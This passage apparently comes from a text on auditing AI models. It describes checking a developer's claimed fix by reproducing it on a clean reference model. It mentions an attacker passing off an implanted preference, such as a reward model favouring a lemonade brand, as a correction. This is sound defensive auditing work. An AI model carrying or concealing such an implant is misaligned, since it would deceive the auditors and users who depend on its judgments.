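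The best defence against a false accusation is to reproduce the correction. The auditor asks the developer what they changed, applies the same change to a clean reference model, and repeats the probe. If the reference model acquires the same unusual preference, the correction explains it; otherwise, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. This also guards against an attacker who describes an implant as a correction. For example, there is no obvious reason why reducing a reward model's preference for length would make it favour one brand of lemonade.
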